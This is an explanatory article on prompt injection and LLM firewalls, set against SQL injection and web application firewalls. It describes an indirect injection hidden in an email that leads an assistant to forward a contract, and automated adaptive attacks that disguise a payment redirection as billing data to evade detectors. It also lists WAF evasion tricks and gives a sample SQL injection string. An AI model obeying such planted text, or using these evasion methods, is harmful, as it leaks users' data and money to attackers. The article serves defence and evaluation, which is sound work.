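# LLM firewalls and prompt injection: what they stop, and what adding another firewall achieves

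## Prompt injection, firewalls and how defences are measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. An LLM firewall is a filter around the model meant to catch such text before the model acts on it.

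Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox. One message looks like an ordinary enquiry from a supplier but contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward a contract to an outside address. The assistant forwards the contract. The user receives a summary and has no reason to suspect anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes almost the same case in a post on the security of its browser assistant.

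### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The assistant in this example is an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools, for instance to read mail, browse the web or send data. These tools increase the damage a prompt injection can do. David C (2025), of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

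This is indirect prompt injection, because the hostile text arrives inside material that the model reads while working. The attacker needs only the victim's email address, not an account on the system or any direct contact with the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) introduced this form of attack. Web pages, shared documents and the output of other tools can also carry the hostile text.

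In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text into the application. Riley Goodside published early examples in September 2022. He prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a user's text, and showed that the user could enter a sentence telling it to write something else instead, and it did. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In both attacks, a program joins its own trusted text with untrusted text in a single string.

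A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its developer's rules, for example to obtain instructions that the developer has trained it not to give. The user is therefore the attacker, not the victim as in the inbox example. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is that an attack is prompt injection only if a program has joined trusted and untrusted text.

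The term "prompt injection" is still used in different ways. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for attacks by someone other than the user or the AI. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, also count jailbreaks in which a user's message imitates a more trusted source, such as the operator's instructions. The difference matters when comparing products, because a filter can be good at catching forbidden requests from users but miss a politely worded instruction in a supplier's email.

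### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the inbox example, that sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails. The model then predicts one token at a time until it has produced an answer or a tool call.

Developers tag each passage with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give the operator's instructions more weight than text in a tool's output. But the tags are themselves tokens in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

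Ye and colleagues measured how much role tags affect a model's internal activity. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity while the model processed identical passages in different role tags, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the probes gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags. The tags therefore had little effect on the results, which depended on the style of the passages. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes found the least confusion between roles and 70% of the time where they found the most.

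A programmer can send a database the command and the data separately, and the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent separation. Willison hoped in 2022 for a model interface that worked this way, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. That argument is about how current models work, and it may not hold for a different design. For now, developers have to use something outside the model to distinguish instructions from data, or train the model to approximate that distinction.

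### Three kinds of firewall

A network firewall allows or blocks traffic by address, port and protocol. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects web requests for known attack patterns such as SQL injection. An LLM firewall inspects the language that passes into and out of a model: prompts, retrieved content, tool outputs or answers. Vendors also sell it as an AI firewall or a guardrail. The category is young, and TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer* cites market estimates as far apart as $30 million and $260 million.

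Neither a network firewall nor a WAF has a basis for blocking the supplier's email. It arrives over the same port and protocol as all other mail, and its hostile line is plain English, with no database command or script. To catch that line, a filter must take into account what it means and that it addresses an assistant. Many LLM firewalls therefore contain a detector, a model that labels text as an injection or as harmless. David C warns that lists of forbidden phrases are a poor substitute because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

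An LLM firewall can sit at any of four points:

1. The user prompt. The filter checks what the user typed. In the example that is a harmless request for a summary, so there is nothing to find.
2. Retrieved content. Many assistants look up passages in a document store and add them to the prompt. If the assistant keeps a searchable index of old mail, the supplier's message can come in by this route.
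3. Tool output. The agent calls its mail tool, and the tool returns the text of the messages. The hostile line enters here in the example, and a filter at this point can remove it before the model reads it.
4. The answer. The filter checks the summary before it reaches the user. By then the agent has already forwarded the contract.

Rik Turner, an Omdia analyst quoted by TechTarget, divides such products into prompt, retrieval and response firewalls. This division suits chatbots better than agents because it has no separate category for tool output. Turner also notes that many current products judge each prompt separately, so they may miss an attack spread over several messages.

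### Attack success, false positives and utility

Researchers compare defences by staging cases like the inbox example and counting the outcomes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment with a simulated office mailbox and calendar, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. Each case pairs a legitimate user task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text sits where a stranger could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program checks the state of the environment, for instance whether an email went out or money moved. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, prefer such fixed checks to a language model as judge, which they consider unreliable. An injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

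The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the defence in place. The false positive rate, which describes the detector alone, is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

This worked example uses figures from *AutoDojo*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026). They placed PIGuard, a detector trained to recognise prompt injection, between the tools and an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. PIGuard scored every sentence of every tool output, and the system deleted the sentences PIGuard flagged. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

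| Measure | No filter | With PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, fixed attack text | 58.6% (228 of 389) | 0.0% (0 of 389) |
| Attack success rate, attack text revised against the target | 52.4% (204 of 389) | 28.0% (109 of 389) |
| Utility, no attack present | 66.7% (38 of 57) | 43.9% (25 of 57) |
| False positive rate | 0% (no detector) | not reported |

PIGuard looks like a perfect filter in the figures for fixed attack text, but the agent completed 13 fewer tasks with it in runs that contained no attack. Everything the filter deleted in those runs was harmless, and Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to the removal of content that the agent needed.

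A low false positive rate can still affect many of an agent's tasks. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and a task requires the agent to read 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags none of them is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so roughly 40% of tasks lose at least one harmless sentence. In a chatbot that receives one sentence per request, the same detector would wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests.

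No single figure is enough to judge a filter. A filter that deleted every email would reduce the attack success rate to zero but leave nothing to summarise, and one that flagged nothing would have no false positives but stop no attacks. Utility measures the damage to the tasks in the test, while the false positive rate helps an operator estimate the damage to its own mail, which will not resemble the test.

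An attack success rate also depends on how many times the attacker can try. If a defence lets through one attack in a hundred and an attacker sends a hundred different emails, each with an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Anthropic calls a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

PIGuard's 0.0% comes from a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks written without the defence in mind, and its 28.0% comes from an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. Both tests used the same agent and the same attack goals.

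Ma and colleagues automated the revision. A second language model wrote an injection, learned only how many of the trial runs it had hijacked, considered why, and wrote a new version, for six rounds. It had no information on which defence was running. In one of their cases the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants the money sent to a different account. The fixed version of the attack gives the assistant an explicit order, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. The revised version contains no sentence that reads as an order. It presents the attacker's account as ordinary billing information, PIGuard lets it through, and the agent pays. (Without a filter the revised attacks did slightly worse than the fixed ones, 52.4% against 58.6%, because the researchers required every revised text to be new, even where a blunt order already worked.)

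Earlier research had already shown the weakness of static tests. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence that thwarts one specific attack. The same cycle had occurred in image recognition, where a 2020 study broke thirteen published defences even though their designers had already tested them adaptively. Attackers may also know far more than how many of their attempts succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers had full knowledge of the defence.

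Newer models resist attacks better, but the results follow the same pattern. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which Ma and colleagues treat as a frontier model, PIGuard again reduced the static attack's success rate to 0.0%. The adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, and utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

The wording of the user's request also matters. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had spelled out the whole task, and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. There were only 24 open-ended cases, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the direction agrees with OpenAI's advice to avoid broad instructions such as reviewing all email and taking whatever action it calls for. Hostile text can pass for part of the task much more easily when the user asks the agent to deal with the inbox than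 when the user makes a fairly narrow request, such as summarising it.

### Two questions for anyone who runs an agent

Analysts quoted by TechTarget regard LLM firewalls as reasonably good protection and increasingly necessary, though as one part of a larger set of controls. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for vendors who can explain how they reduce it.

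The argument for stacking defences, or placing them in series, is that an attack must pass all of them. If each of two filters misses one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred passes both. But if both filters look for text that sounds like an order, an attack that doesn't sound like one passes both, and the second filter adds little except false positives.

Measured results are mixed. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that already resisted most attacks, Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard lowered adaptive attack success from 1.8% to 0.8% and utility from 70.2% to 47.4%. That is 13 fewer completed tasks out of 57 and four fewer successful attacks out of 389, which is too small a difference to count as a finding by their own standard. Anthropic reports a larger reduction in attack success from the improved safeguards around its browser assistant,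 which include classifiers that scan untrusted content. Against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the older ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. Anthropic made these measurements itself, and its chart gives no figures for utility.

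## SQL injection and the web application firewall

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which attackers have used against websites for nearly 30 years. Companies defend against SQL injection by putting a web application firewall (WAF) in front of the application, and by writing the application so that it never mixes its own commands with what a visitor types. The WAF catches many attacks but misses others. The second defence removes the flaw wherever programmers apply it.

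### How the attack works and how a WAF looks for it

SQL is the language in which most web applications give commands to their databases. Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023), in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, use the standard example of a login page, which builds a command from the name and password that a visitor enters:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = 'maria' AND password = 'x'`

A visitor who enters `admin' --` as the name changes the command to this:

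`SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = 'admin' -- ' AND password = 'x'`

The quotation mark ends the name early, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database ignores. The command no longer checks the password, so the attacker logs in as the administrator.

A WAF checks each web request before it reaches the application. Many WAFs use the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of rules from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Floris and colleagues count 319 rules in version 4.0.0, of which 62 target SQL injection. Each rule is a pattern of characters, such as the comment marks in the login example. Each matching rule adds two to five points to the request's score, depending on how serious the attack could be. The WAF blocks the request if the total passes a threshold.

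OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes two separate settings for the operator. The paranoia level, from 1 to 4, determines how many rules are switched on, and the threshold determines how many points a request may collect before it is blocked. Switching on more rules or lowering the threshold can stop more attacks, but it can also block more legitimate requests. Cloudflare, which runs a commercial WAF, offers thresholds of 60, 40 and 25 points, and warns that ordinary file uploads may exceed 25.

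Some WAFs also use allow rules, which describe legitimate input and reject everything else. For example, a customer number field might accept only digits. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns such rules from live traffic, and tests them on attacks that the CRS signatures had let through. Allow rules suit fields with a narrow range of valid input, but are of little use for the body of an email, where almost any sentence is legitimate.

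### Evidence on evasion

The same SQL command can be written in many ways. An attacker can change the case of letters, replace spaces with other blank characters, insert comments, write a number in a different notation, or add a condition that is always true. The database carries out the same command, but the text may no longer match the WAF's pattern.

Floris and colleagues measured the effect on ModSecurity, an open-source WAF, running the CRS. Their tool rewrites an attack in these ways, keeps the versions that lower the WAF's score, and repeats the process for up to 2,000 queries. The table shows the share of attacks the WAF detected with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate requests, which were drawn from real traffic.

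| Paranoia level | Original attacks | Attacks revised against the WAF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fewest rules, the default) | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 42.1% |
| 4 (all rules) | 75.7% | 30.9% |

Level 4 includes every rule in level 1 but detected fewer attacks at the same false positive rate, so adding rules of the same kind made the filter worse. The extra rules also match harmless requests, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%, and more attacks then score below it. Adding rules doesn't always have this effect, since level 2 did slightly better than level 1 on a second dataset of artificially generated queries.

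The rules were still useful when weighted differently. Floris and colleagues replaced the hand-set points with weights learned from traffic and revised attacks, and the best model detected 98.4% of revised attacks on the same dataset. The same tool produced the revised attacks for both training and testing, so attacks produced by a different method might evade the model more often.

Results for commercial products vary widely. *AdvSQLi* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, January 2024) reported successful attacks on all seven WAF services tested. The attack success rate was about 80% against F5's service. Against Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service, it was below 20% when the attack was sent as an ordinary parameter in the web address, and up to 99.7% when the same parameter was in JSON, a common format for structured data. F5 and Wallarm told the researchers within about a month that they had fixed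 the problem, and Cloudflare also made changes.

Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, used language models to write attacks and tested them against ten WAFs. The most successful generator against Cloudflare got 49.5% of its inputs through, and the most successful against AWS got 33.0% through. Open-source WAFs with the CRS had much lower bypass rates. The highest rate on ModSecurity was 16.3% at its default level and 0.3% at level 2. These rates do not show how many legitimate requests the stricter level would block.

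These bypass rates also overstate the danger. Karakoc and Yilmaz manually checked the 813 inputs from one generator that had passed ModSecurity. About 11% were malformed and would fail in the database, and another 29% were always-true expressions that the researchers did not consider a real threat.

A WAF misses some attacks even when nobody revises them. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) describes a test in which a commercial security scanner sent 901 SQL injection inputs to a deliberately vulnerable application. The WAF ModSecurity, at its default level, missed 109 of them.

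An attacker can also leave the attack text unchanged and alter the request around it. The WAF and the application use separate programs to split a request into fields, and these can produce different results. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request that defines the boundary between its parts in two conflicting ways. The WAF uses one definition and extracts a harmless field, while the application uses the other and extracts the attack. The paper reports 1,207 distinct bypasses across combinations of WAFs and application frameworks. Its abstract counts five WAFs as bypassed, but its results table lists AWS as not bypassed.

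Akhavani and colleagues also built a proxy that rewrites or rejects requests that violate web standards, and it stopped every bypass they had found. The proxy depends on a formal standard for web requests. English prose has no such standard, so an LLM firewall cannot reject an email for being ambiguous.

### Parameterised queries

The lasting remedy for SQL injection is in the application. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* puts parameterised queries first among its recommended defences. The programmer writes the command in advance, with placeholders where the visitor's input will go:

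`SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ? AND password = ?`

The application sends the name and password to the database separately from the command. If a visitor enters `admin' --`, the database looks for a user whose name is that entire string, including the quotation mark and hyphens, and finds nobody. The command is already fixed when the input arrives, so rephrasing the input doesn't help the attacker, and the database doesn't need to recognise attacks.

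Parameterised queries leave some gaps. A placeholder cannot stand for the name of a table or column, so OWASP advises programmers to choose those names from a fixed list. A parameterised query also does not check whether a value is true or whether the visitor may use it, so an attacker can still replace their own customer number with someone else's. OWASP therefore also recommends giving each database account as few privileges as possible.

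### One email and five traditional defences

In a variant of the inbox example, the hostile line in the supplier's email is in visible text instead of white text. It asks, in polite business English, for a copy of the current contract to be sent to the supplier's accountant at an outside address. The company has five fairly typical defences. The first four may handle the email or the user's request on the way in, and the fifth checks the assistant's outgoing message.

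| Defence | What it inspects | Why it finds nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network firewall | Address, port and protocol | A mail server has to accept mail from strangers, and this is normal mail traffic. |
| Encrypted-traffic inspection | The certificate, and the decrypted content, which it passes to other scanners | The certificate is valid and the content contains no malware. |
| Mail filter | The sender's domain and reputation, links, attachments, and wording typical of spam or phishing | The attacker owns the domain and has configured it correctly. The message has no link or attachment and resembles other business mail. |
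| WAF | Web requests, for patterns such as SQL commands and scripts | The user's request only asks for a summary, and the email contains no code. |
| Data-loss filter | Outgoing messages, for card numbers, confidentiality labels and chosen keywords | The contract carries no label, and it leaves from an employee's own account. |

In many companies the email would not pass through the WAF, because the assistant fetches messages over an internal connection to the mail server. Moving the WAF onto that connection would not help, since its rules would still detect no code in the message.

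The mail filter and the data-loss filter have the best chance of stopping this attack. A machine-learning mail filter may flag the request, particularly if it resembles known invoice fraud. But companies buy mail filters mainly to protect human readers, who can ignore a suspicious email or call the supplier. A data-loss filter would stop the contract if the company labelled its contracts and blocked labelled documents from going to new recipients. It would not need to detect the injection, and it would also block contracts that employees sent by mistake and some sent for legitimate reasons.

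Buying a second WAF can be worthwhile for the company against SQL injection, because products differ in what they miss. The generator that got 49.5% of its inputs past Cloudflare in Karakoc and Yilmaz's test got none past AWS, so the two in series would have stopped all of them. The benefit is smaller if both products use the same rules, and Floris and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all use the CRS in their commercial WAFs.

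The second WAF does nothing to stop the supplier's email. It checks again for SQL commands and scripts, and the email contains none, so it is almost certain to pass both WAFs. A second network firewall does not help either, because it checks the same address, port and protocol as the first. A further defence can only help if it examines something the existing ones do not, such as what the sentence means to an assistant or whether the assistant should be able to send a contract to that address.

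### The NCSC's argument

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is not SQL injection. He was addressing security professionals who knew web applications well. He had noticed that many of them assumed the two attacks were alike, which he considers dangerous because it leads them to expect an equally complete fix.

His argument starts from how a database works. The database engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Because the engine handles the two differently, a parameterised query can keep them apart whatever the input contains. Some processors have a similar safeguard, which tags areas of memory by purpose and enforces the tags.

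A language model only predicts the next token, and the operator's rules, the user's request and the supplier's email all contribute to that prediction. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to give it less weight, or put a detector in front of the model. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. These measures can make an attack less likely to succeed, but unlike a parameterised query, they don't guarantee that data won't be treated as instructions.

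He therefore advises designers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests the task may not suit a language model.

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but few of them had protected themselves. Better defaults followed after a decade of data leaks. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, with no equally complete fix to adopt afterwards.

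### Attempts to build the missing separation

The NCSC's argument would be much weaker if researchers could build a model that treats instructions and data differently. Researchers have tried, but they first needed a way to measure success. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal measure of separation and a dataset for estimating it from a model's answers. None of the models they tested separated instructions from data well. Careful prompting and additional training either failed to improve separation substantially or made the models less useful. Those models are now old, but the result agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding in 2026 that role tags have little effect on how a model represents a passage.

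A later design changes the model's input as well as its training. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Normally the word "send" has the same embedding in a user's request and in a supplier's email. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) apply a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all data tokens, so "send" has a different embedding in the email than in the request. They report much better separation of instructions and data with no loss of performance, and greater resistance on prompt injection benchmarks even without dedicated safety training.

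ASIDE improves on tags written into the text because the application decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker cannot imitate the operator's instructions just by copying their style. This weakens David C's premise that the model is given no distinction between instructions and data.

His advice still holds, though, because marking a distinction in the input does not enforce it. The model processes rotated tokens in the same layers as all the others, and they still influence its prediction. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in those tokens, whereas a database with a parameterised query cannot execute the visitor's text. Good benchmark results do not prove that the model is secure, since adaptive attackers have broken other models trained to keep instructions and data apart.

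*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the separation as an open research problem. Its proposals include blocks of text that the model can read but not execute, and a separate policy program that decides which content may authorise an action. The aim is a model that can learn facts from an untrusted document without letting the document change its goals or permissions.

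Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would solve only part of the problem. In Ma and colleagues' bill-payment case, the agent had to take an account number from the document, so a model that never obeyed instructions in documents could still have paid the attacker. Parameterised queries have the same limit, as the example of the changed customer number showed. Database designers deal with it through permissions.

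### What traditional firewalls still do around a language model

An application built around a language model is still a web application with servers, passwords and databases. For example, in 2026 the developers of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers, announced a conventional SQL injection flaw in the code that checks a caller's access key. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, according to Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update*. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that a database query did not pass the caller's value as a separate parameter.

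SC Media reports that attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. This kind of gateway stores the company's keys for the model providers, its prompts and the responses, so an attacker who reads its database may not need prompt injection. An LLM firewall that checks the meaning of prompts would not help here, because the malicious text goes to the database and never reaches the model.

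Traditional firewalls are useful against this kind of attack. A network firewall can restrict the gateway to the company's own servers and keep the database and administration pages off the public internet. A WAF can block common forms of SQL injection while the operator prepares an upgrade. Qu and colleagues cite Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used software library, for which Cloudflare and other vendors quickly added rules. The evasion results above are a good reason to install the upgrade anyway.

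Rate limits also slow adaptive attacks. The tool that Floris and colleagues used could send up to 2,000 queries, which would take more than three hours at ten requests a minute. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine a prompt injection, and advises companies to log failed tool calls so that they can notice the early attempts. A rate limit gives companies more time to notice them. It has little effect on an attacker who practises on their own copy of the same assistant and then sends the company a single email.

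Access control limits who can use the assistant and which accounts can reach its tools. It keeps strangers from typing directly into an internal system, but the supplier in the example never logs in. The employee who asks for the summary is allowed to use the assistant, which is allowed to read the employee's mail. Network rules can limit where the agent then sends data, unless they have to allow mail to any address.

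## A commercial LLM firewall: what Cloudflare's product claims to block

A company that already has a WAF can often buy an LLM firewall from the same supplier. Cloudflare (2024) announced one called Firewall for AI on 4 March 2024, and now sells it as AI Security for Apps. It runs on Cloudflare's network as part of the WAF and checks visitors' requests before they reach the application. Unlike the five traditional defences in the previous section, it is designed to assess what a prompt means to a language model.

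At first, Cloudflare's firewall offered only rate limits and a scan of responses for card numbers and access keys, as Molteni explained in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*. A year later, Cloudflare (2025) opened a public test version that could find AI applications on a customer's site and detect personal data in prompts. Cloudflare later added detection of unsafe topics and prompt injection, and the product went on general sale in March 2026. The search for AI applications is free to all Cloudflare customers, but only Enterprise customers can buy the detectors.

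### One request, step by step

Suppose the company in the inbox example runs its email assistant as a web application behind Cloudflare. An employee types a request to summarize the inbox.

The firewall first has to identify which addresses on a company's site, called endpoints, lead to a language model. Cloudflare finds LLM endpoints mainly by their behaviour. Language models answer slowly, and Cloudflare found that 80% of known LLM endpoints sent data at less than 4 kilobytes per second. About 3% of all responses on its network were equally slow, many from other services such as invoice generators. Cloudflare removed the known false matches and the endpoints whose responses hardly varied in size, then labelled the remaining 30,000 or so as LLM endpoints.

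This method needs a certain amount of traffic, according to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), so it may miss a new or rarely used assistant. The firewall scans only requests that go to labelled endpoints and are in JSON format. The August 2026 version of Cloudflare's product overview, *AI Security for Apps*, still lists the JSON restriction.

Next, the firewall extracts the prompt from the request. It can find the prompt in the formats used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other providers. If it doesn't recognise the format, it scans the whole request, which can cause false positives. For example, Cloudflare says a customer's name in a separate field may set off the personal data detector even though the name never reaches the model.

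Several detectors then examine the prompt at the same time, so adding another causes little delay. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps describe a two-second limit on each analysis, after which the firewall uses whichever results it has. They wrote this before Cloudflare released its injection detector, but the current product can also leave a prompt unscored.

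The injection detector scores requests from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, scores below 20 indicate a high likelihood of attack, 20 to 49 a moderate one, and 50 or more a low one. A score of 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request, according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*. A rule that blocks scores below 20 therefore lets unscored requests through, unless the customer writes another rule to block them.

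The last step is the customer's own rule, which can block the request, log it, or make the visitor pass a check for automated traffic. The employee's request for a summary contains nothing suspicious, so it should get a high score and go through to the assistant.

### Which targets have an exact definition

Cloudflare claims to detect four main kinds of unwanted input. Some are much easier to define than others.

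| Target | Exact definition? | Method | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | For some types, such as card or staff numbers | Character patterns and an AI model | Patterns miss details given in ordinary prose; the model flags harmless names and dates |
| Excessive use | Yes, once the customer sets a limit | Estimated token count and rate limits | The limit blocks a long but legitimate prompt |
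| Unsafe topics | No, although the firewall has a list of categories | An AI model | The model misjudges context or recent events |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | No | An AI model that assigns a score | The model flags creative writing and misses subtle attacks |

A company whose staff numbers are the letters EMP and six digits can write a rule that matches exactly that format. Patterns work less well on information in ordinary sentences. Cloudflare gives the example of a user who mentions booking a flight with a Chase card ending in 1111. The sentence reveals the bank and part of the card number, but there is no complete number for a pattern to match.

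Cloudflare therefore also uses a model that recognises names, places, dates and other personal details in running text. The model can flag harmless requests, such as one for the emails that Maria sent on Tuesday, because they contain a name or a date. Cloudflare's *PII detection* warns that blocking every kind of personal data will produce many false positives in most applications, and advises customers to block only the kinds that matter to them, such as card numbers.

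This detector checks what users send to the model. It can catch someone who enters a stolen card number and asks for the matching transactions, but a request for "the last customer's card details" contains no card number to detect.

Excessive use is easier to define because the firewall can count it. An example rule in Cloudflare's *Token counting* blocks any prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. The count is an estimate and the customer has to choose a sensible limit, but an attacker who rewords a long prompt still has to shorten it to get under that limit.

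The firewall detects unsafe topics with Llama Guard 3, an open-source model that sorts prompts into 13 categories, including violent crime and hate speech. Radwan and Deschamps caution that the model may lack information about recent events, which matters for categories such as elections and defamation. Customers can also define their own topics. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* advises a financial company against the topic "finance", because that would match expense reports and questions about prices. A narrower topic, such as a request for financial advice, causes fewer false positives but may miss more of the prompts the company wants to stop.

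Cloudflare defines prompt injection as a prompt intended to subvert the behaviour the developer specified. Applying this definition exactly requires knowing the sender's intention and the developer's instructions. The request from the employee's browser normally contains neither; the application adds the instructions later. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* acknowledges that no character pattern can identify prompt injection, so Cloudflare uses other language models to detect it.

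Those detectors can adapt to new wording better than a fixed pattern can, but they still have to infer an attack from the text. Cloudflare says the lowest scores mean the text strongly resembles known injection patterns. But an attack may look little like earlier ones, as with the revised bill in Ma and colleagues' test, which gave the attacker's account as ordinary billing information.

The same score covers jailbreaks. This is where the product's position helps most, because a jailbreak usually arrives in the user's own prompt.

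### Detection and blocking

The firewall can detect an attack without blocking it. Its detectors run on all requests to labelled endpoints, even if the customer has written no rules. Without rules, the customer can see suspicious prompts in its reports, but the prompts still reach the model.

Cloudflare's marketing sometimes obscures this distinction. The February 2026 product brief, *AI Security for Apps*, lists the feature under the heading "Block prompt injection and jailbreak attempts", but the text beneath describes a score that customers can use in their own rules.

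Cloudflare reasonably leaves the decision to the customer, because a bank's public chatbot and a tool for novelists receive very different prompts, and a creative writing request can resemble an injection. It recommends starting with a rule that only logs, reviewing the prompts it catches, adjusting the threshold and then switching to blocking, so the new firewall stops no injections until that last step.

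Cloudflare labels its score thresholds inconsistently. For prompt injection, it calls a rule that blocks scores below 50 "strict" because it blocks more prompts. For custom topics, it calls a threshold of 20 "strict" and one of 50 "permissive". A customer who assumes the labels mean the same thing in both settings could easily choose the opposite of what they intended.

Customers can combine the injection score with other information about the request. One of Cloudflare's examples blocks a prompt only if its injection score is below 30 and the visitor appears to be a bot. This reduces false positives, but it lets through an attacker who types the same prompt by hand in an ordinary browser. To catch that attacker too, the customer needs a second rule that blocks the most suspicious prompts regardless of who sends them.

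### What the firewall sees from the network edge

The supplier's email exposes a larger gap. The employee's request passes through Cloudflare's firewall, which finds nothing wrong with it. The assistant then fetches the messages directly from the mail server and gives them to the model. The hostile line never passes through the firewall, so even a perfect injection detector there would miss it.

Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists all eight results that a customer can base a rule on, including the injection score, the token count and the kinds of personal data found. They all describe the prompt in the incoming request, rather than a retrieved document, a tool's output or the model's answer.

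Text from a third party can still arrive in a request. Molteni's example of prompt injection is a CV written to manipulate software that screens job applicants. The firewall can scan and score the CV if the website puts its text into a JSON request to a labelled endpoint, but not if the applicant uploads it as a file through an ordinary web form, because that request is not in JSON.

A company that hosts its own model could close part of the gap by placing the model behind Cloudflare as well. The assistant's requests to the model, including the supplier's email, would then pass through the firewall. In the format that OpenAI and many other providers use, tool output goes in the same kind of field as the user's prompt, so the firewall should extract both. But Cloudflare's product brief describes the firewall as sitting between end users and the application, and the documentation for the injection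 score does not cover the score's accuracy on tool output.

Coverage of the model's responses is also limited. Radwan and Deschamps called response handling a major part of their plans. Cloudflare's current reference architecture mentions only a separate WAF feature that can log sensitive data in responses. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* refers customers to AI Gateway, another of its products, for a record of the responses themselves. The only change to AI Security for Apps in Cloudflare's *Changelog* for late October and November 2026 lets customers manage its settings through Terraform, a configuration tool.

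Cloudflare sells other products for other routes. AI Gateway handles an application's traffic to model providers and stores both prompts and responses, according to Cloudflare's *Logging*. Cloudflare's *New DLP topic based detection entries for AI prompt protection* (2025) describes another product, which inspects what employees type into outside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A third controls agents' access to tools. All of these products belong to what Cloudflare calls its AI Security Suite, but a company that buys one does not automatically get the others.

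Akamai, a competitor that also runs a large network, claims wider coverage. Its *Firewall for AI* describes a product that inspects both prompts and responses. Customers can run it on Akamai's network or call it from their own application through an API. The table compares the two products at the four points where an LLM firewall can sit.

| Point | Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Akamai Firewall for AI |
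|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Yes, for JSON requests to labelled endpoints | Yes |
| Retrieved content | No separate check | No separate check described |
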